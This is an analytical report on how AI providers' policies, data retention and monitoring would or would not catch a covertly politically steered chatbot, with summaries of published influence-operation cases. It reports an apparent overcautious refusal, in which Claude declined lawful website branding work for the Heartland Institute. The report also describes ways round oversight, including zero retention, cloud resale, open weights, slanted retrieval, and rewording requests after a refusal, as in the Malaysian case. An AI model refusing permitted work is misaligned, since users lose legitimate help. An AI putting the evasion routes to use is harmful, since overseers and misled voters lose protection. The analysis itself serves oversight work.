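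| Version | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as Party A's | Forbidden as a campaign chatbot | Allowed if it is accurate and tells users that it is an AI | Forbidden, because it promotes a party |
| Unlabelled, promotes Party A | Forbidden as a campaign chatbot | Forbidden, because it hides its sponsor | Forbidden, because it promotes a party |
| Unlabelled, promotes only the cap | Unclear, unless the cap is a ballot measure | Forbidden, because it hides its sponsor | Forbidden, because it promotes a position |

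It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules forbid the third version, because a rent cap is not a candidate or a party, and it is a ballot measure only if voters are due to decide on it. If the cap is Party A's best-known pledge, praising it might count as implied support for the party. The ban on lobbying could also apply, particularly if the assistant urged renters to write to their representatives, but the help page defines only campaigning, not lobbying. OpenAI's general ban on deceit might cover the false claim of independence. A reviewer at OpenAI could find grounds to act, but the deployer could reasonably argue that it had not been campaigning.

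All three versions may break providers' rules on legal advice. When the assistant tells a renter whether a 12% increase is lawful, it applies the law to that person's situation. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review such advice before the renter receives it, but exempts general explanations of the law. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives tailored advice that needs a licence. Either provider might therefore be able to act against the assistant without deciding whether it favours Party A.

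### What the rules miss

If a property company secretly paid for the assistant to argue against the cap, OpenAI's definition of campaigning would probably not cover this, for the same reason that it may not cover the third version. Anthropic's sponsorship rule would apply because it covers any sponsor.

That rule is less useful if the company puts its own name on the product. Suppose the property company offers a branded renters' assistant with hidden instructions to dwell on the drawbacks of rent caps. Users would know who runs it but not that it is instructed to take a side. Anthropic also bars manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour "by impairing decision-making", but accurate answers with selective emphasis may not meet that description. Truth Social's search tool raises the same difficulty, since its users knew whose platform they were on but not that the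 tool's sources favoured one side.

Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at the start of each session or in the interface, but doesn't require them to name the model or its provider. A user who suspects a slant may therefore not know which provider to complain to.

A ministry's chatbot can promote the government's housing policy without mentioning a party or candidate, which may keep it outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning. If the ministry's name is on it, it also complies with Anthropic's sponsorship rule. Both providers can also make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. Neither policy mentions an exception for political persuasion, and OpenAI's main example is national security work. Still,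 an outsider can't be sure that the public rules are the ones a particular government has to follow.

Because usage policies are rules for customers, they also do little to stop a provider from slanting its own product. For example, an xAI employee, not an outside customer, told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

### Whether to ban campaigning or only deception

The main argument for a broad ban is that a provider can apply it by looking at what a product does. OpenAI did not have to find out who had paid for Dean.Bot or whether voters understood what it was. A broad ban also covers open persuasion on a scale people have not had time to adjust to, which is the concern OpenAI cites for its own rules.

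The rule blocks lawful speech. A candidate with no money for staff can't offer voters a clearly labelled chatbot that explains and defends her platform. The rule also burdens campaigns that label their chatbots more than those that call them independent, because the label makes the breach obvious.

It is also hard to decide how broad the ban should be. OpenAI's definition covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, but not a covert assistant that promotes only a policy. Anthropic's 2024 rule covered that assistant by banning the promotion of any political position, which also banned a tenant's political letter to a newspaper. To ban the assistant but allow the letter, a provider needs another test, such as scale or concealment.

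Even a simple rule may go unenforced. While an earlier version of OpenAI's ban was in force, Mozilla Foundation researchers used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised campaign ads in about five minutes. The researchers asked ChatGPT for the ads directly, so the test doesn't show how OpenAI enforces its ban against companies that build products on its models.

A rule against deception is better suited to covert steering, because it doesn't restrict the tenant or the openly partisan candidate and it covers the renters' assistant whether or not the assistant names a party. But applying it depends on facts outside the conversation. Party A could use the same system prompt for the labelled and unlabelled versions of the assistant, and both would give the same kinds of answers to the same questions. Only the logo and the claim of independence would differ, and both are on a web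 page that the provider doesn't host. Anthropic would have to know what that page tells renters and who pays for the assistant. If the page merely left out the funding, Anthropic would also have to judge whether the omission was intentional.

Anthropic has made it easier to act without all those facts. Rijo points out that its previous policy allowed it to restrict or end a customer's access if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only that it suspect one. Anthropic has also added warnings and limits on use to the possible penalties, so it can respond to weak evidence without cutting a customer off. But the lower threshold makes it more likely to penalise a campaign by mistake when the campaign was open about its sponsor.

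## What providers, cloud hosts and platforms can see

Someone applying Anthropic's rule against hidden sponsors to the renters' assistant would have to connect the hidden instructions, the website's claim of independence and Party A's money. No outside company normally sees all three, because the instructions pass through the provider's computers, the claim is on a public web page, and the payment is in a bank record.

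### One request, step by step

Suppose a renter types, "My landlord wants 12% more from March. Do I have to pay?" The website passes the message to the advice organisation's server, which searches the organisation's documents and picks two passages on rent law and one from a Party A briefing. The server sends the system prompt, the passages and the message to the upstream provider in one request, with a key that identifies the organisation's account. The provider runs the model and returns an answer, and the server can cut or add text before the renter sees it. The renter reads the answer under a banner that calls the service independent and neutral, although Party A paid the organisation months earlier.

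In the table below, a party "sees" something if it passes through that party's systems, even if nobody looks at it or keeps a copy. The first column assumes the organisation buys the model directly from the provider, and the second assumes it rents the model from a cloud host.

| Item | Upstream provider | Cloud host | App store or social platform | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | The organisation's | The organisation's | The developer's or page owner's | None |
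| System prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it leaks |
| Retrieved passages | Those in the request | Those in the request | No | Only what the answer cites |
| User's message | Yes | Yes | Only if the chat runs on the platform | Only the auditor's own probes |
| Model's output | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text finally displayed | No | Only if it also hosts the website | Only if the chat runs on the platform | Yes, for its own probes |
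| Label shown to users | Only by visiting the site | Only by visiting the site | Yes, on its own listing or page | Yes |
| Patron's money | No | No | Only if the patron buys advertising there | Only from public records |

Only the advice organisation has access to everything listed in the table. The provider could read the instruction to favour the rent cap but would have to search for the website. An auditor can read the website and the answers but can only guess at the instruction.

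The provider also sees only the passages that the deployer sends. If the document collection contains nothing in favour of building subsidies, no single request will show the gap. A deployer that uses the provider's storage gives it a fuller view. OpenAI keeps document collections that customers upload for searching until 30 days after the customer deletes them, and keeps records of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. A deployer that searches its documents on its own server leaves no such copy with the provider.

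An app store can see the product's description and the developer's account, but usually not the conversations, which run between the app and the deployer's server. A social network can see more if the chatbot answers inside the network's own messaging service, because the network then carries the displayed text, but it doesn't get the system prompt either.

### How long the records last

Whether anyone could reconstruct the renter's request a month later depends on which model the organisation chose and how it bought access. The table gives the terms for the main routes as of late 2026. They come from the companies' own documentation, chiefly OpenAI's, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Microsoft's privacy terms for its Azure cloud, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's rules on abuse monitoring. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for renting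 models.)

| Route | What the company running the model keeps for abuse monitoring | Who can get an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Between nothing and 30 days of prompts and answers; flagged content, up to 2 years | Customers with a zero-retention agreement, except for flagged content |
| Anthropic's API, Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and answers, 30 days; flagged content, up to 2 years | Customers Anthropic expressly authorises |
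| Azure, OpenAI models | Prompts and answers for possible human review, up to 30 days | Customers Microsoft approves |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody needs one |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Eligible customers on request |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable models | All traffic, up to 30 days | Eligible customers, until 31 December 2026 |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
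| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Projects the model's maker approves |

The Anthropic and Azure entries are less certain than they look. Anthropic's developer documentation gives zero retention as the default for most models, whereas its *How long do you store my organization's data?* specifies deletion within 30 days. The Azure figure comes from a Microsoft employee's forum answer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*) because Microsoft's privacy terms describe the storage but don't give a period.

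The longest retention rules mostly depend on how dangerous a model could be in other fields. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company requires 30 days of retention for models it designates as covered because of their abilities in areas such as software engineering, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity. A chatbot doesn't need those abilities to slip in two sentences about rent caps. The covert universal basic income chatbot, for example, ran mainly on DeepSeek V3.2. If the advice organisation rents Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, neither AWS nor Anthropic will have a log of what the organisation told the model.

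How useful a log is also depends on how the deployer steers the model. A hidden instruction is in every request, so a reviewer can find it by reading just one. Slanted retrieval is much harder to recognise, because a Party A briefing among three retrieved passages may be the best match for the question. A reviewer would need hundreds of requests to see that the other side's documents never appear.

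### Zero data retention

Under *zero data retention*, the provider processes the request but does not store the prompt or the answer afterwards. Automated classifiers can still check the full request during processing, but the provider cannot review it later. If a journalist exposed the renters' assistant in June, and the provider's classifiers had flagged nothing in May, the provider could not look up what the deployer had told the assistant to do.

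OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. This is sensible when the customer is a hospital, but with a covert political operator, OpenAI would be relying on a customer that wants to hide what it is doing.

Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and could then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Covert advocacy for a housing policy seems unlikely to meet that standard, and the notice would give the deployer time to rewrite its prompt before logging began.

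### Buying the model from a cloud

When a deployer rents a model through a cloud, the cloud company usually replaces the model's maker as the party able to see the deployer's requests. Microsoft says that prompts and answers on Azure are not available to OpenAI. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs the models in accounts their makers cannot access. OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore be unable to see any of the deployer's requests, even though it built the model and wrote the usage policy.

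An investigator who knows only that a chatbot "runs Claude on AWS" can't tell which company to ask for records, because Anthropic sells Claude on Amazon's cloud in two ways. AWS processes the data when customers use Bedrock, and Anthropic processes it when they use a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud has a similar pair of options. Anthropic also processes the data when customers buy Claude through Microsoft.

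The terms also change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that anyone using that model on Bedrock had to let AWS send prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described that setting as a leftover and said that AWS now keeps the data and does any human review itself, sharing nothing with model makers. Google Cloud's documentation still says that Anthropic requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. These two statements can't both be right for the same service, and a deployer's contract would have to settle which applies.

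Cloud hosts can act on what they see. AWS may email a customer to ask how it uses Bedrock, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. But a cloud host may not look for the same things as the model's maker. Microsoft monitors for breaches of its own code of conduct and product terms, while AWS monitors for breaches of the model makers' policies as well as its own.

Customers can also reduce what the host reviews. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review, leaving only automated checks. It has warned that detection may then be less accurate. Google exempts customers with a Master Agreement from prompt logging for most Gemini models.

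### The Kennedy campaign's chatbot

Resale can let a deployer use a provider's models for purposes the provider bans, as happened in the 2024 US presidential race. OpenAI banned campaign chatbots that January and suspended the company behind one of them, Dean.Bot. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign later had a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Wired's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.’s Microsoft-Powered Chatbot Is Back Online* (2024) reported that the campaign had reached the models through a company called LiveChatAI, which used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Wired called this an apparent loophole. The chatbot disappeared after Wired's reporters asked about it and returned about 24 hours later.

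The campaign described the chatbot as an "interactive FAQ for our supporters", according to Neowin's *Another US presidential candidate's chatbot has been shut down*. The Social Science Research Council wrote in a later overview of AI in campaigns that OpenAI had suspended the chatbot and that it returned after switching model providers. But Wired, which reported the events as they happened, still called the chatbot Microsoft-powered in its headline about the return. Wired's account is better evidence that the chatbot ran through Azure, though it doesn't rule out a later switch.

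The campaign used OpenAI's model through two other companies, LiveChatAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had no contract with the campaign and, on Microsoft's current terms, would have received none of the prompts. Microsoft's direct customer was presumably LiveChatAI, whose account would have carried traffic for many unrelated businesses. The chatbot was openly branded for a famous candidate, and anyone could find it on the campaign's website. Reporters would have had much less evidence to work from if it had been covert.

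### Open weights on private machines

If a deployer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the provider receives no account details, prompts or answers, and has no service to suspend. If the deployer rents only the computers from a cloud host, the host can see who pays and how much processing they use, but it doesn't normally inspect the prompts or answers.

When a deployer rents an open-weight model as a hosted service, the host can see the requests but may not store any of them. For example, AWS's rule for storing flagged traffic on Bedrock covers OpenAI's closed models but not its open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b.

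The option of running an open-weight model also limits what stricter monitoring could achieve. If providers began to read political system prompts closely, a determined patron could switch to such a model for the price of a graphics processor and some technical help. The patron would lose some quality, but covert persuasion may not need the best model. Careless and honest operators would remain with the monitored providers.

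The auditor has the same black-box access to a chatbot whether it runs on a private machine or on OpenAI's API. If the deployer runs open weights privately, what the auditor learns through that access may be all the evidence any outsider has.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Providers also study how people use their models without having staff read transcripts. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024, and first applied it to a million conversations from its consumer chatbot. Clio works in stages:

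1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of, for example, what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, or *cluster*, again without private details.
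4. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.
5. A model arranges the surviving clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse the result.

The minimum cluster size in the fourth stage can hide a small deployment, but it also protects people whose conversations are unusual. A cluster of three people asking about the same eviction in a small town could identify them even if its title contained no names.

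In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 200 million conversations a week, samples one million of them and drops any cluster with fewer than 100. The renters' assistant has 8,000 conversations a week, which is busy for a small charity. At a sampling rate of one in 200, about 40 of these enter the sample. Even if the system put all 40 in one cluster, it would drop that cluster.

It probably wouldn't group the 40 conversations together. The model would summarize each as a user asking whether a rent increase was lawful, leaving out the two sentences about the rent cap. Conversations from every other legal-advice tool would get similar summaries, so the 40 would disappear into a large cluster on tenancy law. A rule that requires several accounts would also exclude the deployment, however busy it was, because its thousands of renters reach the provider through one API account.

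A provider could use the first stage to check whether the system prompt tells the model to favour a political position, rather than to identify what the user wanted. It could also analyse each customer's traffic separately, which avoids the minimum size but gives up some of the privacy it protects.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use AI at work, also draws on millions of anonymised conversations, according to Anthropic's overview of its safety practices. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a different approach for enforcement, called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across one customer's related requests. The text stays either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn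 the type of activity and how severe it is, but can't read the conversations.

Such a system does not need to discard small deployments, so it could in principle flag the renters' assistant, but only if OpenAI had defined a signal for covert political steering. The examples in the announcement are people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and AI agents that continue after being told to stop.

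A flag would also be hard to check. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and choose what to share with OpenAI. A bank wrongly flagged for fraud research has good reason to share the relevant exchange, but the advice organisation could decline or share a few harmless conversations. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists appeals among the unsolved problems in a 2026 conference talk (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

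### How closely providers should look

Renters tell an assistant like this one about their income, their debts and their disputes with their landlord. Someone living in a flat without permission may admit it. The renters have no contract with the upstream provider and may not know which company it is. The longer their conversations are stored, the more time thieves, courts and governments have to obtain them.

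Deployers have reasons to object to providers storing and inspecting their data. OpenAI says its customers handle health data, financial records and confidential business plans, and that requirements to retain data can conflict with their legal duties. Inspecting for political slant adds another risk, because a provider must sort its customers by what they argue for in order to find covert advocacy. A government could use the resulting list of parties, unions and dissident groups to put pressure on them. The provider's staff might also judge some views more harshly than others.

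In most deployments, the provider or the host is the only outsider that handles the hidden instruction. Users can't consent to steering they don't know about, and auditors have to infer the instruction from the model's answers. If that company agrees never to read the instruction, the deployer can be fairly confident that nobody will find it unless it leaks.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one works. To detect such misuse, Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read it, through a controlled process such as responding to an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic is now also introducing an option for organisations to keep the monitoring data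 in cloud storage that they control, which is closer to OpenAI's design.

To detect covert political steering, a provider could keep dated copies of system prompts alone, check them automatically, and have a person read one only if it is flagged. A system prompt usually comes from the deployer and is the same for every user, so this would reveal a lot about the deployer but very little about individual users. Some deployers put users' names or past conversations into the system prompt, which the provider would have to strip out, and many regard their prompts as trade secrets. The checks would also miss slanted retrieval and deployers running open weights. Even so, this approach would preserve the most direct evidence of hidden instructions while intruding on users' privacy far less than storing every conversation.

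### What a visible system prompt leaves open

A reviewer at the provider who reads the instruction to favour the rent cap learns what the deployer wanted the model to do, but not what the renters believe they are using. The same instruction could be used in the labelled or unlabelled version of the assistant, a practice opponent for a school debating club, an internal tool that helps Party A's staff rehearse their arguments, or a study like the universal basic income experiment.

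An instruction to keep the prompt secret would not settle the matter, since ordinary businesses use such instructions too.

The reviewer can also wrongly conclude that a deployer discloses its funding. A prompt may tell the model to begin with "Party A funds this service", but the deployer's software can delete that sentence before anyone reads it, and the provider receives no copy of the final page.

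To find out what users see, the reviewer has to identify the website and visit it. Identifying it can be difficult because requests arrive from the deployer's server, and a web contractor's account may serve a dozen clients. The reviewer could ask the customer which product the prompt belongs to, but the answer would come from the party under suspicion. Even if the reviewer finds the right page and it carries an accurate funding notice, the customer may have added the notice only after receiving the provider's email.

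## How providers find and stop political misuse

Providers cannot visit every customer's website, so their staff look closely only at accounts that automated checks flag or outsiders report. Staff investigate these accounts, close those that break the rules and share what they learn. Most of the cases they publish concern *influence operations*, which are coordinated, deceptive efforts to shape public opinion, and most of those operations mass-produced articles or posts. The renters' assistant would look very different to an investigator because it gives sound legal advice and adds two sentences about a rent cap.

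### From signal to investigation

Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that check text for signs of a violation) and has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. A classifier can detect little from one message, because rewriting a news story for another audience is ordinary newsroom work. It becomes suspicious only when the same account does it thousands of times for dozens of supposedly unrelated newspapers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes looking for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

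The most detailed public account of such investigations is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes nine influence operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so the cases are weak evidence of what typical misuse looks like.

A social network usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. A model provider may notice it earlier, while the people behind it are still planning and drafting, but cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves the model. Anthropic's investigators rely on public sources, press reports and data from other companies to find that out.

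Repetition is one of the clearest signals. Software that calls a model thousands of times tends to send the same instructions each time, and accounts that send the same unusual instructions probably have the same owner. Shared hosting can connect websites in a similar way.

Operators also reveal who they are and how they work through what they tell the model. In three Iranian operations, users tried to hide where they were but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts used to ask ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how the operation worked.

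The organisation behind the renters' assistant would leave investigators less evidence, because it wrote its hidden instruction once and the messages that follow come from real renters with different problems. It would be easier to catch if its staff also used a chatbot to draft the instruction or write a progress report for Party A.

### Four operations and the people behind them

Anthropic traced about 70 news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites posed as local newsrooms, used fictitious reporters, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each audience. All the sites ran on one hosting deployment, which let investigators tie them to a single operator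 account.

That identified the contractor but not its customers. The network sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants, as a business might if it sold to anyone who paid. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the Congo conflict, because 318 articles were about Congo and typically supported its government. But those articles were under 4% of the total, so they are weak evidence of who paid. Anthropic could not confirm any customer and found no sign that a government was directing the work.

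The Malaysian case also involved a seller, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections and sold access to it. The platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and published a fake news site. Its operators also fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician. Anthropic says its internal detections found the account but doesn't say what triggered them. Claude had refused several requests and recognised one dossier as political defamation, but the operator softened the wording and carried on building.

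Someone used the platform to request a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The request suggests who stood to gain, but anyone who wanted to help or please him could have placed it. Anthropic does not name a paying customer. It found that the company had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but found no evidence that the company got one.

In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to invent news favouring the Awami League, a party that has been out of power since 2024. A custom program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The known output is at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Anthropic says its own investigations found the operation, and it included the fixed output format among the clues it shared with other companies.

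One of the operator's own messages read "no one knows the news is fake", which showed that the deception was deliberate. Anthropic found no proof that the party, the Awami League, had directed or paid for the work, and an unpaid supporter could have produced the same stories. Anthropic also could not identify which channels had published the full output.

Anthropic found that a patron was behind a network in the Central African Republic. The investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group, about a network around a radio station in the capital, Bangui. A Russian speaker there was using Claude to write daily material that promoted Russia and attacked France, and to make it read like the work of local journalists. The same person also used Claude to draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president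 and to Russia.

Anthropic concluded that the Russian state directed the operation. It linked the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner and that Russian foreign intelligence is believed to have taken over in late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner had already reported that Wagner created and funded the station, and it independently confirmed the identities of the people in the network. Anthropic assesses, but does not claim to have proved, that the operator was Politology's local media coordinator. It gives no audience figures for the broadcasts.

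Investigators can sometimes identify a patron without this kind of help if the operator writes the name down. In another case, an operator used a file of standing instructions across hundreds of sessions to give Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The file listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended readers, and Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the operation was linked to UAE government officials. The file served much the same purpose as a system prompt, so a provider can learn a lot from standing instructions when they spell out the aim, but the renters' assistant's instruction mentions only a rent cap.

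### OpenAI's October 2026 cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that both relied on people or institutions that were not what they seemed. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

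Those reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees wrote much of its published material themselves and seem not to have known they were working for Russians. Anyone who checked only the centre's articles for machine-written text would have missed the operation.

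Operators' reports to their bosses are also a poor guide to what an operation achieved. OpenAI found the Russian operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI still rated the operation category five of six on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. Anthropic rated the French and Malaysian networks category two, the Bangladeshi one category three and the Central African one category four.

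OpenAI did not formally attribute the Russian operation, though it saw signs of a connection to Politology. The Iranian accounts wrote under the names of seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm. Investigators would have to find the firm before they could ask who had hired it.

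### Bans and shared evidence

In all of these cases, the provider closed the accounts. A ban cuts off access to the model but doesn't remove what has already been published, so other companies have to deal with the websites and social media accounts. Anthropic gives them *indicators*, details they can search for in their own records, such as web domains, account names and hosting addresses. For the French network, these included the identifier of the shared hosting deployment. Both providers also pass information to the authorities, though Anthropic does so only where it considers this appropriate.

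Removed operators can return under new accounts or move to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says they may also use different models for different parts of an operation. In a Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after an earlier removal. Anthropic then found an account asking Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts, written to look like spontaneous support for a government minister. The same person had used the same format to advertise retail brands. Anthropic thought the work was plausibly aligned with Kenya's ruling coalition but did not identify the organisation responsible.

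Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again as well, and has built detections based on that operation's habits. Because these detections match behaviour, they can work even when the name and payment details are new.

If a provider banned the renters' assistant, the most useful indicators to share would be its web address and the wording of its hidden instruction, because a second provider could search for both. But sharing would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labelled an honest tenants' group a covert propagandist, the group could lose access to several models at once without knowing where the label came from.

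### Chatbots among the published cases

None of Anthropic's nine cases or OpenAI's two October cases involves a deployer secretly slanting a chatbot that people consulted for help. The closest is an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators had a Claude-based AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved.

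In those conversations, as with a steered chatbot, a hidden instruction shaped what people heard from someone they trusted. But the main deception was about who was speaking. Renters know they are talking to a machine but don't know that someone has told it to take a side. There was also much more evidence than the renters' assistant would provide. The operators kept long-term memory files with lists of approved sources and banned words, and their messages referred to the movement's leadership and to work "per our contract". Anthropic established that at least four of the operators worked for the movement's official media, though it could not verify how much control the movement's leaders had.

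Providers have acted against chatbots that talked to voters, but the best-known examples were open about their candidate. In 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi, the company behind Dean.Bot, which NY1 (2024) called the first known case of OpenAI restricting AI use in a political campaign. OpenAI said Delphi had been "knowingly violating" its rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024), while Delphi said it had mistakenly believed the bot was acceptable. OpenAI didn't have to settle that disagreement to enforce a ban on campaigning, but a provider enforcing a rule against intentionally hiding a sponsor would have to determine intent.

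Covertly slanted chatbots don't appear in these reports, perhaps because they are rare, because providers have found some but not published the cases, or because providers' methods are poorly suited to finding them. The last explanation is probably at least part of the reason. A steered assistant can run from one account, under the deployer's real name, and answer a different question every time, so it would lack the clues that exposed the fake newsrooms.

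### What Anthropic's election tests measure

Anthropic also tests how its models respond to political misuse, and in April 2026 it published results from two such tests. These results are not rates of detecting misuse. The first test used 600 single prompts, and a response counted as appropriate if the model declined a harmful request or helped with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake.

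The second test simulated whole conversations in which someone tries to run an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. The lower scores make sense because an operator can split a campaign into requests that each look harmless. The Malaysian platform's builders got further help from Claude by rewording requests it had refused.

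Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person prompting them at each step. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to see what the models could do, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

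The 94% figure measures how a model behaved in conversations that Anthropic wrote, not the share of influence operations that Anthropic catches. A model can refuse a request without anyone investigating the account, or comply with a request that a classifier then flags. To estimate a detection rate, a provider would need a set of deployments that it already knew were steered. It could have a separate team secretly set up 100 slanted assistants under ordinary customer accounts and count how many its investigators found.

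The tests are also weak evidence about assistants like the renters' one. Its hidden instruction is to make true statements about a housing policy, which is hardly the kind of request a model should refuse, and the renters' own questions are innocent. In the universal basic income experiment, Claude usually argued the side it was told to. Anthropic notes that monitoring and its own system prompt give its deployed models extra protection. But the system prompt it describes, which includes instructions on political neutrality, applies to the Claude.ai chatbot, not to products that deployers build through the API.

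### When a model refuses lawful work

Models can also refuse to help organisations that aren't hiding anything. Donald Kendal, who directs a centre at the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, complained about one such refusal in The Blaze in June 2026. By his account, a colleague was using Claude to design a website for the institute's climate conferences and asked for ideas to make Heartland's branding more prominent. Claude declined, describing Heartland as known for promoting climate change denial and saying that helping would make "climate misinformation more polished and persuasive".

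Kendal calls this censorship and compares it to a power company denying electricity to a newspaper because of its politics. He argues that if AI tools become as essential as their makers predict, refusing them to groups with unpopular views will distort markets and public debate. His evidence is one exchange that a colleague shared with him. He quotes Claude's reply but not the conversation before it, so it is hard to tell what prompted the refusal or whether Claude would refuse again.

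Kendal describes a refusal by the model, not enforcement against a customer. He mentions no warning, suspension or ban, and the column includes no response from Anthropic. Claude's reply ended with an invitation to clarify if it had misread the situation, so the colleague could have explained the request, tried again in a new conversation or used another tool. A customer who loses an account has to ask the provider's staff, not the model, to reverse the decision.

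The request would also have made the website's sponsor easier to see, whereas Anthropic's sponsorship rule forbids hiding a sponsor. Claude objected to the content it expected the site to carry. A model that judges requests by an organisation's reputation can therefore refuse an open advocate but help a covert one with an unfamiliar name.

A refusal doesn't necessarily reveal much about a real operation either. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI learned far more from those reports than from the refused request.

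### Why most automated flags could be wrong

A provider could look for covertly steered deployments directly, using a classifier that checks every customer's system prompt and a sample of answers. If steering is rare, even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent customers. In an invented example, 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 deployments are covertly steered. The classifier flags 90% of the steered deployments (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its *false positive rate*), so it flags 900 steered deployments and 9,990 innocent ones.

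| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly steered | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not covertly steered | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The provider gets 10,890 flags, of which 900, or about 8%, are correct. If it suspended every flagged customer, it would punish about 11 innocent customers for each guilty one.

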